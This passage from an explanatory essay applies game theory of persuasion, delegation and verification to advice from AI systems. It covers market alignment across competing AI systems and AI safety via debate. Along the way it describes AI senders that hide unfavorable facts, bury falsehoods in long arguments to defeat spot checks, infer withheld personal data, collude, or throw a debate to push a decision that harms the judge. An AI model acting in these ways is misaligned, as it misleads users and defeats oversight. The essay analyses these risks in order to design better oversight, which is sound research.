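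A rule that depends on what he says guarantees her fewer correct verdicts. Suppose she convicts with probability $x$ when he says "guilty" and acquits when he says "innocent". With an honest prosecutor she gets $70+30x$ verdicts right, and with one who accuses everyone she gets $70-40x$ right. For every three correct verdicts she could gain if he is honest, she risks losing four if he accuses everyone. Committing to the rule in advance doesn't change this ratio.

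A receiver can ignore the sender without knowing his aims or abilities, and if she really does ignore him, his skill at arguing makes no difference. Ignoring him may be hard once she has heard him, so it is safest not to listen at all. But she then gives up whatever she could have learned from him. A judge who ignores a prosecutor with an 80% chance of being honest gets 16 fewer verdicts right than one who trusts him. The more an honest AI knows, the more its users lose by ignoring it.

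### Letting the sender decide, within limits

A receiver who knows roughly what the sender wants can often do better. The town could let the engineer choose the height of the flood wall, up to a maximum. Economists call this delegation. Bengt Holmström analyzed the problem in the 1970s, and Melumad and Shibano solved cases like the flood wall in 1991. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) covers more general preferences, assuming the receiver can't pay the sender according to what he reports or does.

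If the town commits to a formula for turning the engineer's reports into walls, it is in effect delegating the choice to him. He will work out which report leads to the wall he likes best and submit that report, so the formula lets him choose from a fixed set of walls. The town therefore only has to decide which walls to include in the set.

With a bias of 0.12 and no limits, the engineer always builds 0.12 too high, and the town loses $0.12^2$, or 0.0144. This is already less than half of the 0.0352 it loses in the best cheap-talk equilibrium. If the town caps the wall at height $c$, he builds $\theta+b$ when that is below the cap and $c$ otherwise. The town's expected loss is

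$$b^2(c-b)+\frac{b^3+(1-c)^3}{3}.$$

The first term covers the cases in which he gets the wall he wants, and the second covers those in which the cap stops him. The loss is smallest at $c=1-b$, where it equals $b^2-\frac{4}{3}b^3$. For a bias of 0.12, the best cap is 0.88. The town's losses under the different arrangements are:

| Arrangement | $b=0.04$ | $b=0.12$ | $b=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town ignores the engineer | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
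| Best cheap talk, one message | 0.0132 | 0.0352 | 0.0833 |
| Engineer decides, no cap | 0.0016 | 0.0144 | 0.0625 |
| Engineer decides, best cap | 0.0015 | 0.0121 | 0.0417 |

At a bias of 0.25, cheap talk does not help the town, but letting the engineer decide up to a cap halves its loss. Delegation helps the town whenever the bias is below 0.5. It also helps the engineer, whose expected loss at a bias of 0.12 falls from 0.0496 in the best cheap-talk equilibrium to 0.0046 under delegation.

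The town wouldn't gain by banning heights in the middle of the range. If it ruled out heights between 0.4 and 0.6, an engineer who wanted 0.45 would build 0.4, and one who wanted 0.55 would build 0.6. The walls would be just as high on average but would fit the need less well. Alonso and Matouschek show that a menu without gaps is optimal when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

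Delegation fails with the prosecutor, who would convict everyone if he could choose the verdicts. With 100 cases, the judge could instead let him choose 30 people to convict. He would then lose nothing by naming the guilty, but he would have no reason to prefer them to the innocent.

The town needs to be able to enforce the cap and to have a fair idea of the engineer's bias. If it sets the cap at 0.88 because it thinks the bias is 0.12, but the bias is really 0.5, it loses 0.137, much more than it would by ignoring the engineer. This cap is worse than ignoring the engineer whenever the bias is above about 0.36.

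Delegation is more valuable when the sender knows more, because his knowledge goes into the decision. But a cap on the wall's height doesn't stop the engineer from putting it in the wrong place or buying the concrete from a friend. An AI agent with a spending limit could also find a purchase that is within the limit but bad for its user, and it is more likely to find one when it can search more options.

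### The temptation to overrule the sender

If the engineer asks for a wall of 0.50, the town can work out that $\theta$ is 0.38, and would rather build a wall of that height. But if he expects the town to overrule him, he will ask for more, and his request becomes cheap talk. A request at the cap of 0.88 doesn't create this problem. $\theta$ could then be anywhere from 0.76 to 1, and the average is 0.88, so the town is content to build what he asked for.

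Overruling the engineer once reduces the town's loss by 0.0144. If later engineers hear about it and the town falls back on the best cheap-talk equilibrium, it loses an extra 0.0231 on every later wall. The town will therefore keep its word if, after each wall, there is at least a 38% chance that it will need another. A town that needs only one wall would have to bind itself in some other way, such as by signing a contract.

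Alonso and Matouschek (2007), in *Relational delegation*, study receivers who can commit only partly, including those who keep their promises because they will face the same situation again. They find that a cap is still best when the bias is small, for any smooth distribution of the state. For some levels of commitment and bias, the receiver does best by leaving the sender no discretion.

### Checking one claim

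A receiver can gain even from a sender who wants the same thing in every state, like the prosecutor, if she can check part of what he says. Glazer and Rubinstein's *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004) considers a receiver who needs to know two facts but can check only one.

In one of their examples, an employer wants to hire a candidate only if he did well enough on average in his two previous jobs, but she has time to interview only one of those employers. Suppose his performance in each job is a number between 0 and 1, all pairs of numbers are equally likely, and she wants to hire him if the two numbers add up to at least 1.

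If she picks a job herself and hires him when his score there is at least 1/2, she makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time. She does better if he chooses which employer she interviews and she hires him when the score is at least 2/3. She then makes three kinds of mistake:

- She rejects candidates who deserve the job but scored below 2/3 in both.
- She hires candidates who scored at least 2/3 in the first job but too little in the second.
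- She hires candidates who scored at least 2/3 in the second job but too little in the first.

On a graph of the two scores, each of the three groups fills a triangle with two sides of length 1/3, so each has a probability of 1/18 and her total chance of error is 1/6. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule with a single check does better. The threshold has to be above 1/2 because the candidate will show her his better score. At a threshold of 1/2, she would again be wrong a quarter of the time.

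A receiver who can check only one fact cannot avoid every mistake. Suppose a candidate deserves the job only if he was good in both previous jobs. If the employer hires him after confirming that he was good in one of them, she would also hire someone who was good only in that job. Suppose there are three candidates, one good in both jobs, one good only in the first, and one good only in the second. Glazer and Rubinstein show that under any rule with one check, the employer's probabilities of making a mistake about each of them add up to at least 1.

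A receiver should sometimes choose at random what to check. In another of their examples, a lawyer says that two witnesses against his client contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one of them. Suppose each witness tells one of three stories, all nine combinations are equally likely, and the judge wants to release the suspect only if the stories differ. Learning only one story doesn't help her, so without the lawyer's account she does best to release every suspect, and is wrong a third of the time.

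She can instead make the lawyer report what each witness said, toss a coin to decide which report to check, and release the suspect if that report is true. A lawyer whose witnesses disagree can tell the truth and always pass. If they agree, he has to misreport at least one of them, and the judge will catch him at least half the time. She is now wrong in only one case in six.

The lawyer's eloquence doesn't affect this result, because the judge relies only on what she checks. But if he can predict the coin toss, he can always lie about the witness she won't check. A single check also protects the receiver less when a claim rests on many facts. If the sender falsifies one fact out of 1,000, a random check has a 99.9% chance of missing it. Glazer and Rubinstein assume that the receiver can't punish a liar. If she could, one check would deter him only if the penalty were at least 999 times what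 he gained by lying. An AI that can assemble very long and detailed cases would therefore weaken this defense unless the receiver could also check more facts.

### When a promise adds nothing

Unlike the town, the employer has no reason to break her rule. A candidate whose better score is 0.7 deserves the job with probability 4/7, while one whose better score is 0.6 deserves it with probability 1/3. If candidates always show their better score, an employer who updates her beliefs will arrive at the 2/3 threshold without having promised anything. Glazer and Rubinstein prove more generally that, in problems with two facts and finitely many possible values, the receiver can follow an optimal rule in equilibrium without commitment.

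Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017), in *Evidence Games*, extend the result to receivers who choose a reward, such as a salary, instead of a yes or no. They show that commitment adds nothing under these conditions:

- The sender always wants a higher reward, whatever he knows.
- He can show all his evidence or hide some of it, but can't forge any.
- If revealing everything pays as well as hiding something, he reveals everything, and there is a tiny chance that he does so anyway.
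- Whatever the receiver believes, one reward is best for her, and she does steadily worse as the reward moves away from it in either direction.

In an example from Hart and colleagues, a dean wants to pay a professor what he is worth. Half of all professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good news, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The other quarter have bad news and are worth 30. Professors with good news show it and get 90. Those with bad news hide it, so the dean can't tell them from professors with no evidence and pays both groups 50, their average value.

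To get professors to reveal bad news, the dean would have to promise to pay them at least as much for it as for silence, although they are worth less than the professors with no news. The best he can do is pay both groups 50, which makes the average squared error in his salaries 150. If he promised to draw no conclusion from silence and paid silent professors 60, the error would rise to 225. Hart and colleagues apply this reasoning to the right to remain silent, and argue that courts should be free to draw adverse inferences from a defendant's silence.

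A promise can help if the sender doesn't always want more. In another of their examples, half the professors have no evidence and are worth 60. The other half have bad news, are worth 30, and want a salary as close as possible to 50, because a higher one would bring duties they dislike. Without a promise, the dean can't separate the two groups. He pays everyone 45, and his average squared error is 225. If he promises 30 for bad news and 75 for silence, those with bad news prefer 30 and reveal it, and his error falls to 112.5. With salaries of 35 and 65, it would fall to 25. But once a professor has stayed silent, the dean knows the professor is worth 60 and would like to pay that instead, so the dean faces the same temptation as the town.

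A promise can also rule out a bad equilibrium. In the example where the prior probability of guilt was 60%, a prosecutor who could prove guilt might never bother to, because the judge would convict anyway. Suppose he always has proof when the defendant is guilty. If the judge binds herself to acquit without proof, he has to produce it to get a conviction, and all her verdicts will be right. But if he has proof in less than a third of the cases where the defendant is guilty, she does better to convict everyone. So she still has to know how often he has proof, and the promise doesn't protect her if she is wrong about that.

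### Limiting what the sender can learn

A receiver may be able to limit what the sender learns before he designs his message. *Limiting Sender's Information in Bayesian Persuasion* (Ichihashi, 2019) shows when this benefits a receiver with two possible actions.

We can turn one of his examples into a story about a garage that advises a car owner on whether to replace a part. Three states are equally likely, and both sides get 0 if she leaves the part alone:

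| State | Owner's payoff from replacing | Garage's payoff from replacing |
|---|---|---|
| The part is failing | 1 | 1 |
| The part is fine | −1 | 1 |
| Replacing it would damage the car | −1 | −1 |

If the garage can find out everything, it commits to recommending replacement in the top two states. The owner is indifferent and follows the recommendation. She gets 0 on average, the same as if she ignored the garage, and the garage gets 2/3.

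Now suppose the garage can test only whether the part is failing. When it isn't, the garage is equally likely to gain or lose 1 by replacing it, so it gains nothing on average from recommending the work. It recommends replacement only when the part is failing, and the owner and the garage each get 1/3. Ichihashi proves that whenever limiting the sender's information helps the receiver, the best limit for her is to let the sender learn what she would choose to tell him if she had the information and he made the decision.

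Ichihashi has online retailers in mind, which use personal data both to make useful recommendations and to steer customers. In a numerical example that fits this case, the right limit on the seller's information raises the buyer's expected payoff from 0 to 0.3. The most she could get with perfect information is 0.4.

The limit works only because the garage sometimes loses by replacing the part. Ichihashi shows that if the sender wants the same action in every state, as the prosecutor does, no limit on the sender's information changes the receiver's payoff. In general, limits can't help the receiver when there are only two states, even if she has many actions.

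More capable senders are also harder to keep uninformed. If the garage can tell from the car's mileage and the sound of the engine whether replacing a part would damage the car, banning the test achieves nothing. Similarly, an AI system could use what a user has told it to infer personal facts she withheld.

The judge can also gain by hiding her threshold. The prosecutor built a stronger case when he wasn't sure whether she needed a 50% or a 70% probability of guilt. If her threshold is 50%, she gets 87 verdicts right when he is unsure of it, compared with 70 when he knows it. This protection, too, disappears if he can infer her threshold from her past verdicts.

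### When both sides can commit

A judge who can't hide her threshold might bind herself to a higher one before the prosecutor chooses his investigation. If she commits to convict only when the probability of guilt is at least 70%, he wins 43 convictions and she gets 87 verdicts right. If she insists on certainty, he has to reveal the truth, so he wins 30 convictions and all her verdicts are right. He goes along with this because he prefers 30 convictions to none.

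The prosecutor's 60 convictions in ordinary Bayesian persuasion therefore depend partly on his moving first. In *Information Bargaining*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) separate this advantage from the advantage of knowing more, and argue that moving first gives the sender most of his leverage. They treat persuasion as bargaining over a signaling scheme and a rule for responding to it. Either side can refuse to cooperate, the receiver by ignoring the messages and the sender by making them uninformative. If either does, the judge gets 70 verdicts right and the prosecutor gets no convictions.

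The Nash bargaining solution, which Lin and colleagues discuss, is one of several ways to predict a fair agreement. It picks the outcome that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over refusing. In the courtroom, full disclosure gives each side a gain of 30, for a product of 900, which no other scheme exceeds. An investigation that wins 50 convictions, for example, gives the prosecutor a gain of 50 and the judge 10, for a product of 500.

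Lin and colleagues also had language models play the bargaining game. In the basic version, the two sides shared a total of 2/3, and the side making the proposals could get between 1/3 and 2/3. When the same side made every proposal, OpenAI's o3 captured nearly the whole total for that side, averaging 0.66. When the two sides took turns, the side whose proposal ended the game averaged 0.49, about halfway between an equal split and taking everything. Each average comes from only 12 runs. The researchers told the models to be rational and self-interested, so the runs show how the models solved the game but are weak evidence of how a deployed system would treat its users.

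A receiver can bargain only if she knows what the sender wants and the sender believes her threat. In the courtroom, the judge's threat to ignore the prosecutor's favorite investigation is believable because she gains nothing by following it. But suppose he offers a better investigation, one that raises the probability of guilt to 60% when it points to guilt. She would get 80 verdicts right by following it, and 10 fewer by holding out for the whole truth. A prosecutor who can predict when she will give in can offer an investigation just informative enough that she does.

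Someone using an AI system also rarely gets to move first. The developer has usually fixed the system's behavior before she types anything, and one user's threat to ignore the system gives the developer little reason to change it. A regulator or a large customer could move first, like the judge who announces her threshold in advance, by setting the standard of evidence before the developer trains the system.

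## Does it help to hear several senders with different aims?

A single user has little power over an AI developer, but she can ask a rival's system the same question. Whether this helps her depends on what the senders can prove and how much their aims conflict.

### Rivals with proof

The naive buyer described earlier reads nothing into silence, so she pays 3 to sellers who hide a quality of 1 or 2. She overpays by 0.6 on average across all five qualities. If a rival also knows the quality and wants the price to be low, he will prove the quality when it is 1 or 2, and the seller will prove it when it is 4 or 5. The buyer then always pays the right price, without having to think about why anyone is silent.

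In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that competition between senders can reduce or even remove the receiver's need for skepticism and prior knowledge if the senders' interests are sufficiently opposed. A sophisticated, well-informed receiver may not need competition, because they can infer from a sender's silence that the withheld information is unfavorable to the sender. In general, though, competition isn't enough to protect an unsophisticated receiver. For example, a second seller who also wanted a high price would hide the same 1s and 2s.

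The rival must also be able to find the evidence. If he finds it only half the time, the naive buyer still overpays by 0.3 on average. An AI that searches far more thoroughly than its opponents could therefore keep much of its advantage.

Competition may also protect the buyer without informing her. Suppose a seller has run twenty tests and shows her three passes, as in the earlier example, while a rival shows her three failures from the same tests. She no longer buys by mistake. But nearly every product passes at least three of the tests and fails at least three, so she is back at her prior of 50%.

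### Experts with only words

Suppose two engineers both know the right height for the flood wall, $\theta$, and both want it higher than that, one by 0.04 and the other by 0.12. The town asks them separately and builds to the lower figure. If one tells the truth, the other can't raise the wall by exaggerating and doesn't want to lower it, so neither gains by lying when the other is honest. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, credit this observation to Vijay Krishna and John Morgan.

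The rule fails if the engineers hear each other. The first can say $\theta+0.04$, and the second has no reason to give a lower figure. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) studied experts who speak in turn and found that no equilibrium reveals everything they know. The receiver never benefits from consulting both experts if they are biased in the same direction, but she always does if they are biased in opposite directions.

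An example shows how much opposed experts can add. Suppose the first engineer wants the wall 0.12 higher than is best for the town, and the second wants it 0.04 lower than is best. The first names a height, and the second may reply with a lower one. The town believes the reply only if it is at least 0.08 below the first height, because if the first engineer had told the truth, the second would gain nothing from a wall that low.

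Suppose $\theta$ is 0.50. If the first engineer says 0.50, the second wants 0.46 but would have to reply with 0.42 or less, which is no closer to 0.46 than 0.50 is, so he agrees. If the first says 0.54, the second replies with 0.46 and gets the wall he wants. The first engineer ends up with a lower wall than if he had been honest, so he tells the truth.

This works whenever $\theta$ is above 0.08. Below that, no reply can be low enough, so the first engineer says "low" and the town builds to 0.04. The town's expected loss is about 0.00004, compared with 0.0352 in the best equilibrium with the first engineer alone and 0.0132 with the second alone. But the town has to know the second engineer's bias. If he really wants the wall 0.06 too low, he will dispute even honest figures, and the town will usually build 0.08 too low. Krishna and Morgan found that a longer debate, in which the experts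 can rebut each other, may lead to full revelation.

A receiver with more than one thing to decide can avoid the conflict by asking each sender only about the things on which their interests align. Battaglini (2002) proved in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that two senders can generally reveal a state with several dimensions, however large their conflict of interest with the receiver. Suppose a planner wants a wall to be lower than the town does, to save the view, but agrees with the town about its length. A contractor wants the wall to be longer but agrees about its height. The town can ask the planner about the length and the contractor about the height, and neither has a reason to lie. Similarly, a doctor choosing between two companies' drugs could ask an AI whose developer has no stake in either.

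Meyer and colleagues explain that Battaglini's method fails when the receiver's options are limited or she doesn't know the direction of each bias. If the town's budget is tight, the planner can exaggerate the length to make the town save money on the height. If the town doesn't know what each expert wants, it doesn't know which question to ask him. Meyer and colleagues give exact conditions under which the receiver can still learn everything. When the reports contradict each other, her response has to deter both senders from lying, whatever their biases are.

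### Rivals who design the evidence

Competition can also help when senders design the evidence in advance. Suppose the prosecutor and a defense attorney can each commission tests, and the judge sees all the results. If she thinks guilt is possible but less than 50% likely, she will acquit, so the prosecutor gains by ordering another test. If she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely but not certain, she will convict, so the defense attorney gains by ordering one. They stop only when she is certain of guilt or innocence, so she gets all 100 verdicts right instead of 70.

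A second prosecutor might not help the judge. Once one prosecutor runs the investigation that wins 60 convictions, the other gains nothing by revealing more. Both revealing everything is also an equilibrium, because neither can take back what the other has revealed, but it isn't the only one.

According to Yachbes and Tardos's summary, Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica identified conditions in 2017 under which competing senders reveal at least as much as colluding ones. Gentzkow and Kamenica's model lets each sender correlate the results of his tests with the other's in any way he likes. In the courtroom, this allows each side to order a further test on exactly the evidence that hurts it.

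### Several misaligned AI systems

Collina and colleagues apply this idea to a user who can consult several AI systems, none of which shares her aims. They assume that each developer commits to a conversation rule, an assumption questioned in an earlier section. If the systems' biases roughly cancel out, the user doesn't need to find an aligned system.

Let $u(a,y)$ be the user's payoff from action $a$ in state $y$, and $U_i(a,y)$ the payoff of system $i$ or its developer. Collina and colleagues assume that there are weights $w_i$, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant $c$ such that for every action and state,

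$$\Big|\sum_i w_i\,U_i(a,y)+c-u(a,y)\Big|\le\varepsilon.$$

In other words, some weighted average of the systems' payoffs is always within $\varepsilon$ of the user's own, apart from a constant. This condition is called approximate market alignment. The user doesn't have to know the weights.

The main illustration is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system aims to help the patient but also to sell its sponsor's drug. Every sale by one company is a lost sale for the others, so if all the companies have a system on the market, these commercial interests cancel out when averaged.

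Suppose drug A is right for 30% of patients and drug B for the rest. The doctor gets 1 for prescribing the right drug and 0 for the wrong one. Each company gets the doctor's payoff, plus 0.8 if she prescribes its drug and minus 0.8 if she prescribes its rival's. With only A's system, she is in the judge's position. The system would recommend A for 60% of patients, and she would be right 70% of the time, no better than if she always prescribed B. She would learn nothing from B's system alone, since she already prescribes B.

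Suppose both systems are available and have reached an equilibrium. Either company could switch to a system that tells the doctor everything. She would then always be right, and A's company would get 0.68 on average and B's 1.32. Since neither company gains by switching, each must already be getting at least that much, so together they get at least 2. Their gains and losses from sales cancel, so their total is always twice the doctor's success rate. A total of at least 2 therefore means she is right every time.

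Collina and colleagues prove three main results, which make different assumptions about the user:

| | What the user does | What else must hold | How well she does in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result | Knows all the rules, talks to every system, updates correctly and takes the best action | A perfectly aligned system could lead her to exactly the right action | Within $2\varepsilon$ of what that system would give her |
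| Second result | States her honest estimates in every round, then usually picks the action that looks best | Her own information is worth less to her once she has the systems' information | Within $2\varepsilon$, plus further errors, of the best possible |
| Third result | Evaluates every system, then uses only the best one | Nothing more | Within $2\varepsilon$ of what an aligned system would give her |

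In the second result, the user chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda\mu}$, where $\mu$ is her estimate of its payoff and $\lambda$ measures how reliably she picks the action with the highest estimate. If $\lambda$ is 10 and she estimates the payoffs of two treatments at 0.8 and 0.6, she picks the first 88% of the time. This rule lets the proof work with approximate information, because a small difference in what the systems tell her changes these probabilities only slightly.

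The second guarantee is very weak in practice, however. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, she is guaranteed a payoff within 0.3 of the best only after about $10^{22}$ rounds of conversation, even if $\varepsilon$ is zero. She may do well much sooner, but the theorem doesn't show it.

The third result is closer to how companies buy software. If the best system available to the user served her much worse than an aligned one would, any developer could get her to choose its system by offering the aligned rule. Market alignment implies that at least one developer would gain by doing so, even if it cares only about what she does and not about being chosen. But to compare the systems, she must be able to measure how good her decisions are with each.

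### Do the biases cancel in practice?

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted combination of AI systems matches a user better than any single system. In one experiment, the language model GPT-4.1 mini scored 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, following a prompt to judge them like an ordinary person. These scores stood in for the user's preferences. The researchers then had another model reword the prompt in 100 ways and treated each version's scores as those of a different AI system.

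They fitted the weights on part of the data and tested them on the rest. With all 100 systems, the best weighted average had a mean squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single system. In a similar experiment with film ratings from MovieLens, where the target was the average rating by real viewers, the error was about 71% lower, or 75% lower if the weights didn't have to add up to 1. A simple average did worse than the best single system on the film ratings, so the weights mattered. The results were similar when the systems started from six distinct characters, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst or, for the films, fans of different genres.

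A third test used OpinionQA, which contains answers to American opinion surveys from people and from nine language models. For 50 randomly chosen people in each of four surveys, the best combination of the models' answers with non-negative weights consistently came closer to a person's answers than the best single model.

These experiments support the claim that combinations match people better, but they don't show that $\varepsilon$ is small. $\varepsilon$ bounds the largest error over all actions and states, while the experiments measured average squared error. A combination could be nearly right about most films but badly wrong about the one decision that matters. In the ETHICS experiment, the same model simulated the user and the systems, so any bias in that model couldn't appear as a disagreement between them.

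Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria of the game in which the user picks one system. They used three small payoff tables, one based on MovieLens, with up to six systems. Each system started with the signaling scheme it would use without rivals. The systems the user hadn't picked then took turns looking for a scheme that would win her over and leave them better off, until none could find one. The researchers also searched for the equilibrium that was worst for the user.

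The receiver's payoff never fell below the theoretical minimum, though it sometimes equaled it. In most cases, adding a second system raised her payoff substantially. With the MovieLens table, about a quarter of the groups of systems settled on an equilibrium that was better for her than the worst one. No language models talked to anyone in these simulations, so they test the mathematics, not how real systems would behave.

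### What could spoil the competition

Market alignment is least plausible when the systems share a bias. Collina and colleagues show that if each system's payoffs equal the user's plus an independent random error that averages zero, a simple average of enough systems' payoffs will be close to the user's. With ten actions and ten states, their formula requires about 1,660 systems to be 95% sure that $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.05.

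AI systems whose developers train on similar data and copy each other's methods won't make independent errors. If half the variance in their errors is common to all the systems, averaging the answers of 100 systems still leaves just over half the variance. If both drug companies would rather sell any drug than see the doctor prescribe rest, and only 30% of patients need a drug, the companies are like two prosecutors, and the doctor may do no better than if she ignored them both.

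Even if their biases cancel, the companies can collude. Suppose A's company now gains 3 when the doctor prescribes A and loses 3 when she prescribes B, while B's company loses 1 and gains 1. Weights of 1/4 and 3/4 still cancel these interests, so in equilibrium she is always right. But if B's system kept quiet and A's used the prosecutor's scheme, A's company would gain 1.5 on average and B's would lose 0.9. A's company could pay B's 1.2 for its silence, and both would profit. The doctor would again be right only 70% of the time. Without such a payment, any deal that left both companies at least as well off as honesty would also leave the doctor at least as well off, because her payoff is a weighted average of theirs.

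The systems also have to take account of each other. Collina and colleagues give an example in which a prosecutor and a defense attorney each design evidence as if the other didn't exist. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, so the judge would convict everyone if she had no evidence, and the prosecutor therefore reveals nothing. The defense attorney's evidence points to innocence for every innocent defendant and half the guilty ones. Out of 90 defendants, the judge acquits 30 innocent and 30 guilty people. She gets 60 verdicts right, the same number as if she had convicted everyone. In equilibrium, when each lawyer responds to the other's strategy, she would get all 90 right.

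Reaching an equilibrium may be hard. Yachbes and Tardos report that Safwan Hossain and colleagues proved in 2024 that with several independent senders, even finding one sender's best reply is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. Finding an equilibrium is also hard in general. But the proof for the doctor only compares a company's present payoff with what it would get if its system told her everything. Companies that checked this one alternative, and switched whenever it gave them a higher payoff, would protect her even if they never found their best replies. More capable systems might be better at recognizing when honesty would raise a company's payoff, which could help protect the doctor.

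The first theorem also assumes that the user draws the right conclusions from what she hears. The example of the two lawyers showed that competing interpretations can leave a receiver with her prior belief, and she can do worse than that if one side argues much better. Suppose the doctor believes whichever system sounds more convincing, and that this is A's system for 90% of patients who need A and 80% of those who need B. She is then right for only 41 patients in 100, although she would be right for 70 if she ignored both systems. If she instead judged the systems by their patients' results, as in the third theorem, she would notice that A's system was making her decisions worse.

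### Debate between AI systems

*AI Safety via Debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposed using this kind of competition to supervise AI. Two AI systems take turns arguing about a claim, and a human judge picks a winner. Each debater's only objective is to win, so one's gain is the other's loss. According to Collina and colleagues, the hope is that honesty will be the equilibrium strategy because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

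The debaters' opposed interests help because an opponent can tell the judge where to look. A single random check will almost certainly miss one false fact among 1,000, but an opponent who knows which fact is false can point to it, and one check is then enough. If he points to a true fact instead, the check shows that his accusation was false. Opposed interests don't help if the debaters can only make assertions, since a liar can assert as much as an honest debater.

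Debate could work even with a judge who is only slightly better than chance. Suppose two equally skilled debaters each choose an answer to a question. If they choose different answers, the judge picks the true one with probability $p$, and if they agree, each wins half the time. When $p$ is above one half, the true answer is the better choice whatever the opponent does. At $p=0.6$, a debater who lies against an honest opponent wins 40% of the time instead of 50%. Both debaters therefore give the true answer, so the judge always gets it, even though she would pick correctly in only 60% of debates where they disagreed.

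If $p$ is below one half for a question, the same reasoning leads both debaters to give the false answer, so the judge always gets it wrong. The accuracy of debate therefore depends on how many questions have a true answer that is easier to defend than a false one, and the judge may not be able to tell which questions those are.

A false argument can also be so long and tangled that an honest opponent knows it is wrong but can't find the faulty step. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras worked on the theory of debate in a 2024 paper and in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). According to Collina and colleagues, the two papers are about on which problems an honest debater can win with limited computing power, when the judge can consult human judgment only a limited number of times. A guarantee of this kind is only as good as those human judgments, and it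 doesn't show that training will produce debaters who find the honest strategy.

Collina and colleagues see their model as an extension of debate to many systems that may share some goals and that care about what the user does rather than about winning. The difference matters even with two debaters. Suppose a win is worth 1 to each of them, but both would gain 5 from a decision that harms the judge. The game is then no longer zero-sum, and each debater does better by losing than by exposing a false argument for that decision.

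## Do people and language models play these games as the theory predicts?

Economists have tested all three models in the laboratory, with volunteers as senders and receivers. Most predictions about the direction of an effect are correct. For example, people communicate less when their interests diverge. Predictions about amounts are less accurate, mainly because people are more honest and more trusting than they would be in equilibrium.

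### Cheap talk in the laboratory

Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's theory with a state that could take five values. Senders' messages revealed more about the state than the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on the messages more than they would in that equilibrium. Both sides' average payoffs were still very close to those in the equilibrium.

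Later experiments found much the same. *Numeric vs Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) cites a 2020 survey by Blume, Lai and Lim for two regularities over 25 years of research. Less information gets through when the two sides' preferences are further apart, as the theory predicts, but there is little or no sign that senders divide the states into intervals. In equilibrium, the engineer with the flood wall says only "low" or "high", whereas a human sender in his position tends to name a figure and inflate it. Most of these experiments let senders choose only a number, and Minozzi and Woon say it is unclear whether such limited messages are enough to test the theory.

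Lafky, Lai and Lim discuss two explanations for why people reveal so much. Senders may prefer to be honest, or they may think only a few steps ahead, which economists describe with level-k models. In the flood wall example, the least sophisticated engineer tells the truth, and the least sophisticated town believes him. An engineer who thinks one step further expects the town to believe him, so he reports $\theta+b$. A town that anticipates this subtracts $b$, an engineer who anticipates that town reports $\theta+2b$, and so on.

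After any limited number of steps, the engineer's figure still reveals $\theta$ except near the top of the scale, where he can't add the full amount because reports stop at 1. With a bias of 0.12, an engineer who tries to add 0.24 has to report 1, or just under it, whenever $\theta$ is above 0.76. Each step therefore destroys some information, but after a few steps his figure still conveys much more than it would in equilibrium.

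If people overcommunicate because they can't reason far enough, a sender who reasons better would reveal less, but if they do it because they dislike lying, reasoning ability wouldn't matter. *Cheap Talk Games*, a replication with Taiwanese subjects, provides some evidence that limited reasoning plays a part. It found overcommunication in both a five-state game and a simpler three-state one, but behavior was closer to equilibrium in the simpler game.

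Senders can also become less honest with practice. Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, Preference Uncertainty, and Jamming*, had two senders with private preferences send messages to one receiver. The senders consistently exaggerated, and did so more as the experiment went on, until communication broke down.

### Reading silence

In disclosure experiments, receivers' mistakes help the sender. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) let senders prove a product's quality or stay silent. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, whereas unraveling would have led nearly all of them to disclose. Many receivers overestimated the product's quality when the sender stayed silent.

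Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected of each other. Senders' decisions to withhold closely followed their beliefs about how receivers would react, and those beliefs were accurate on average. So ordinary people could already predict this mistake well enough to profit from it.

The receivers were lenient when they didn't get repeated feedback. If the buyer who pays 3 to silent sellers learned the true quality after each purchase, she would see only 1s and 2s, and would soon stop paying 3. The 2015 version of Jin, Luca and Martin's paper found that receivers also drew better inferences when they learned how often senders disclosed at each level of quality. But someone who asks an AI system to summarize a long document may never find out what it left out, and probably doesn't know how often such systems omit bad news.

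### Commitment in the laboratory

Fréchette and colleagues ran their single game, in which a message follows the announced rule with probability $\rho$, as an experiment. They varied both $\rho$ and whether senders could lie. In the courtroom example, the theory predicts these results for 100 defendants:

| What the prosecutor can do | No commitment | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the truth but not misreport it | 30 convictions, all of guilty people | 60 convictions, half of innocent people |
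| Misreport the truth | No convictions | 60 convictions, half of innocent people |

To get the full-commitment result when he can't lie, the prosecutor needs an odd rule. He promises to stay silent about all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones, and to prove the innocence of the other 40. A defendant he stays silent about is then 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts.

Commitment should thus make messages less informative when senders can't lie, and more informative when they can. Fréchette and colleagues found both effects. In an extra treatment, described in their *Supplement to “Rules and Commitment in Communication”* (2022), the receiver needed stronger evidence before she would act. In slides on an early version of the study, Fréchette (2017) reports that senders give more information to a more demanding receiver, as the prosecutor does when the judge requires a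 90% probability of guilt.

However, senders conveyed more information than the theory predicts when they couldn't lie, and less when they could. Fréchette and colleagues attribute this to a form of "commitment blindness" in some senders. A prosecutor who ignored his own power to commit would prove every guilty defendant's guilt if he couldn't lie, and would call everyone guilty if he could lie.

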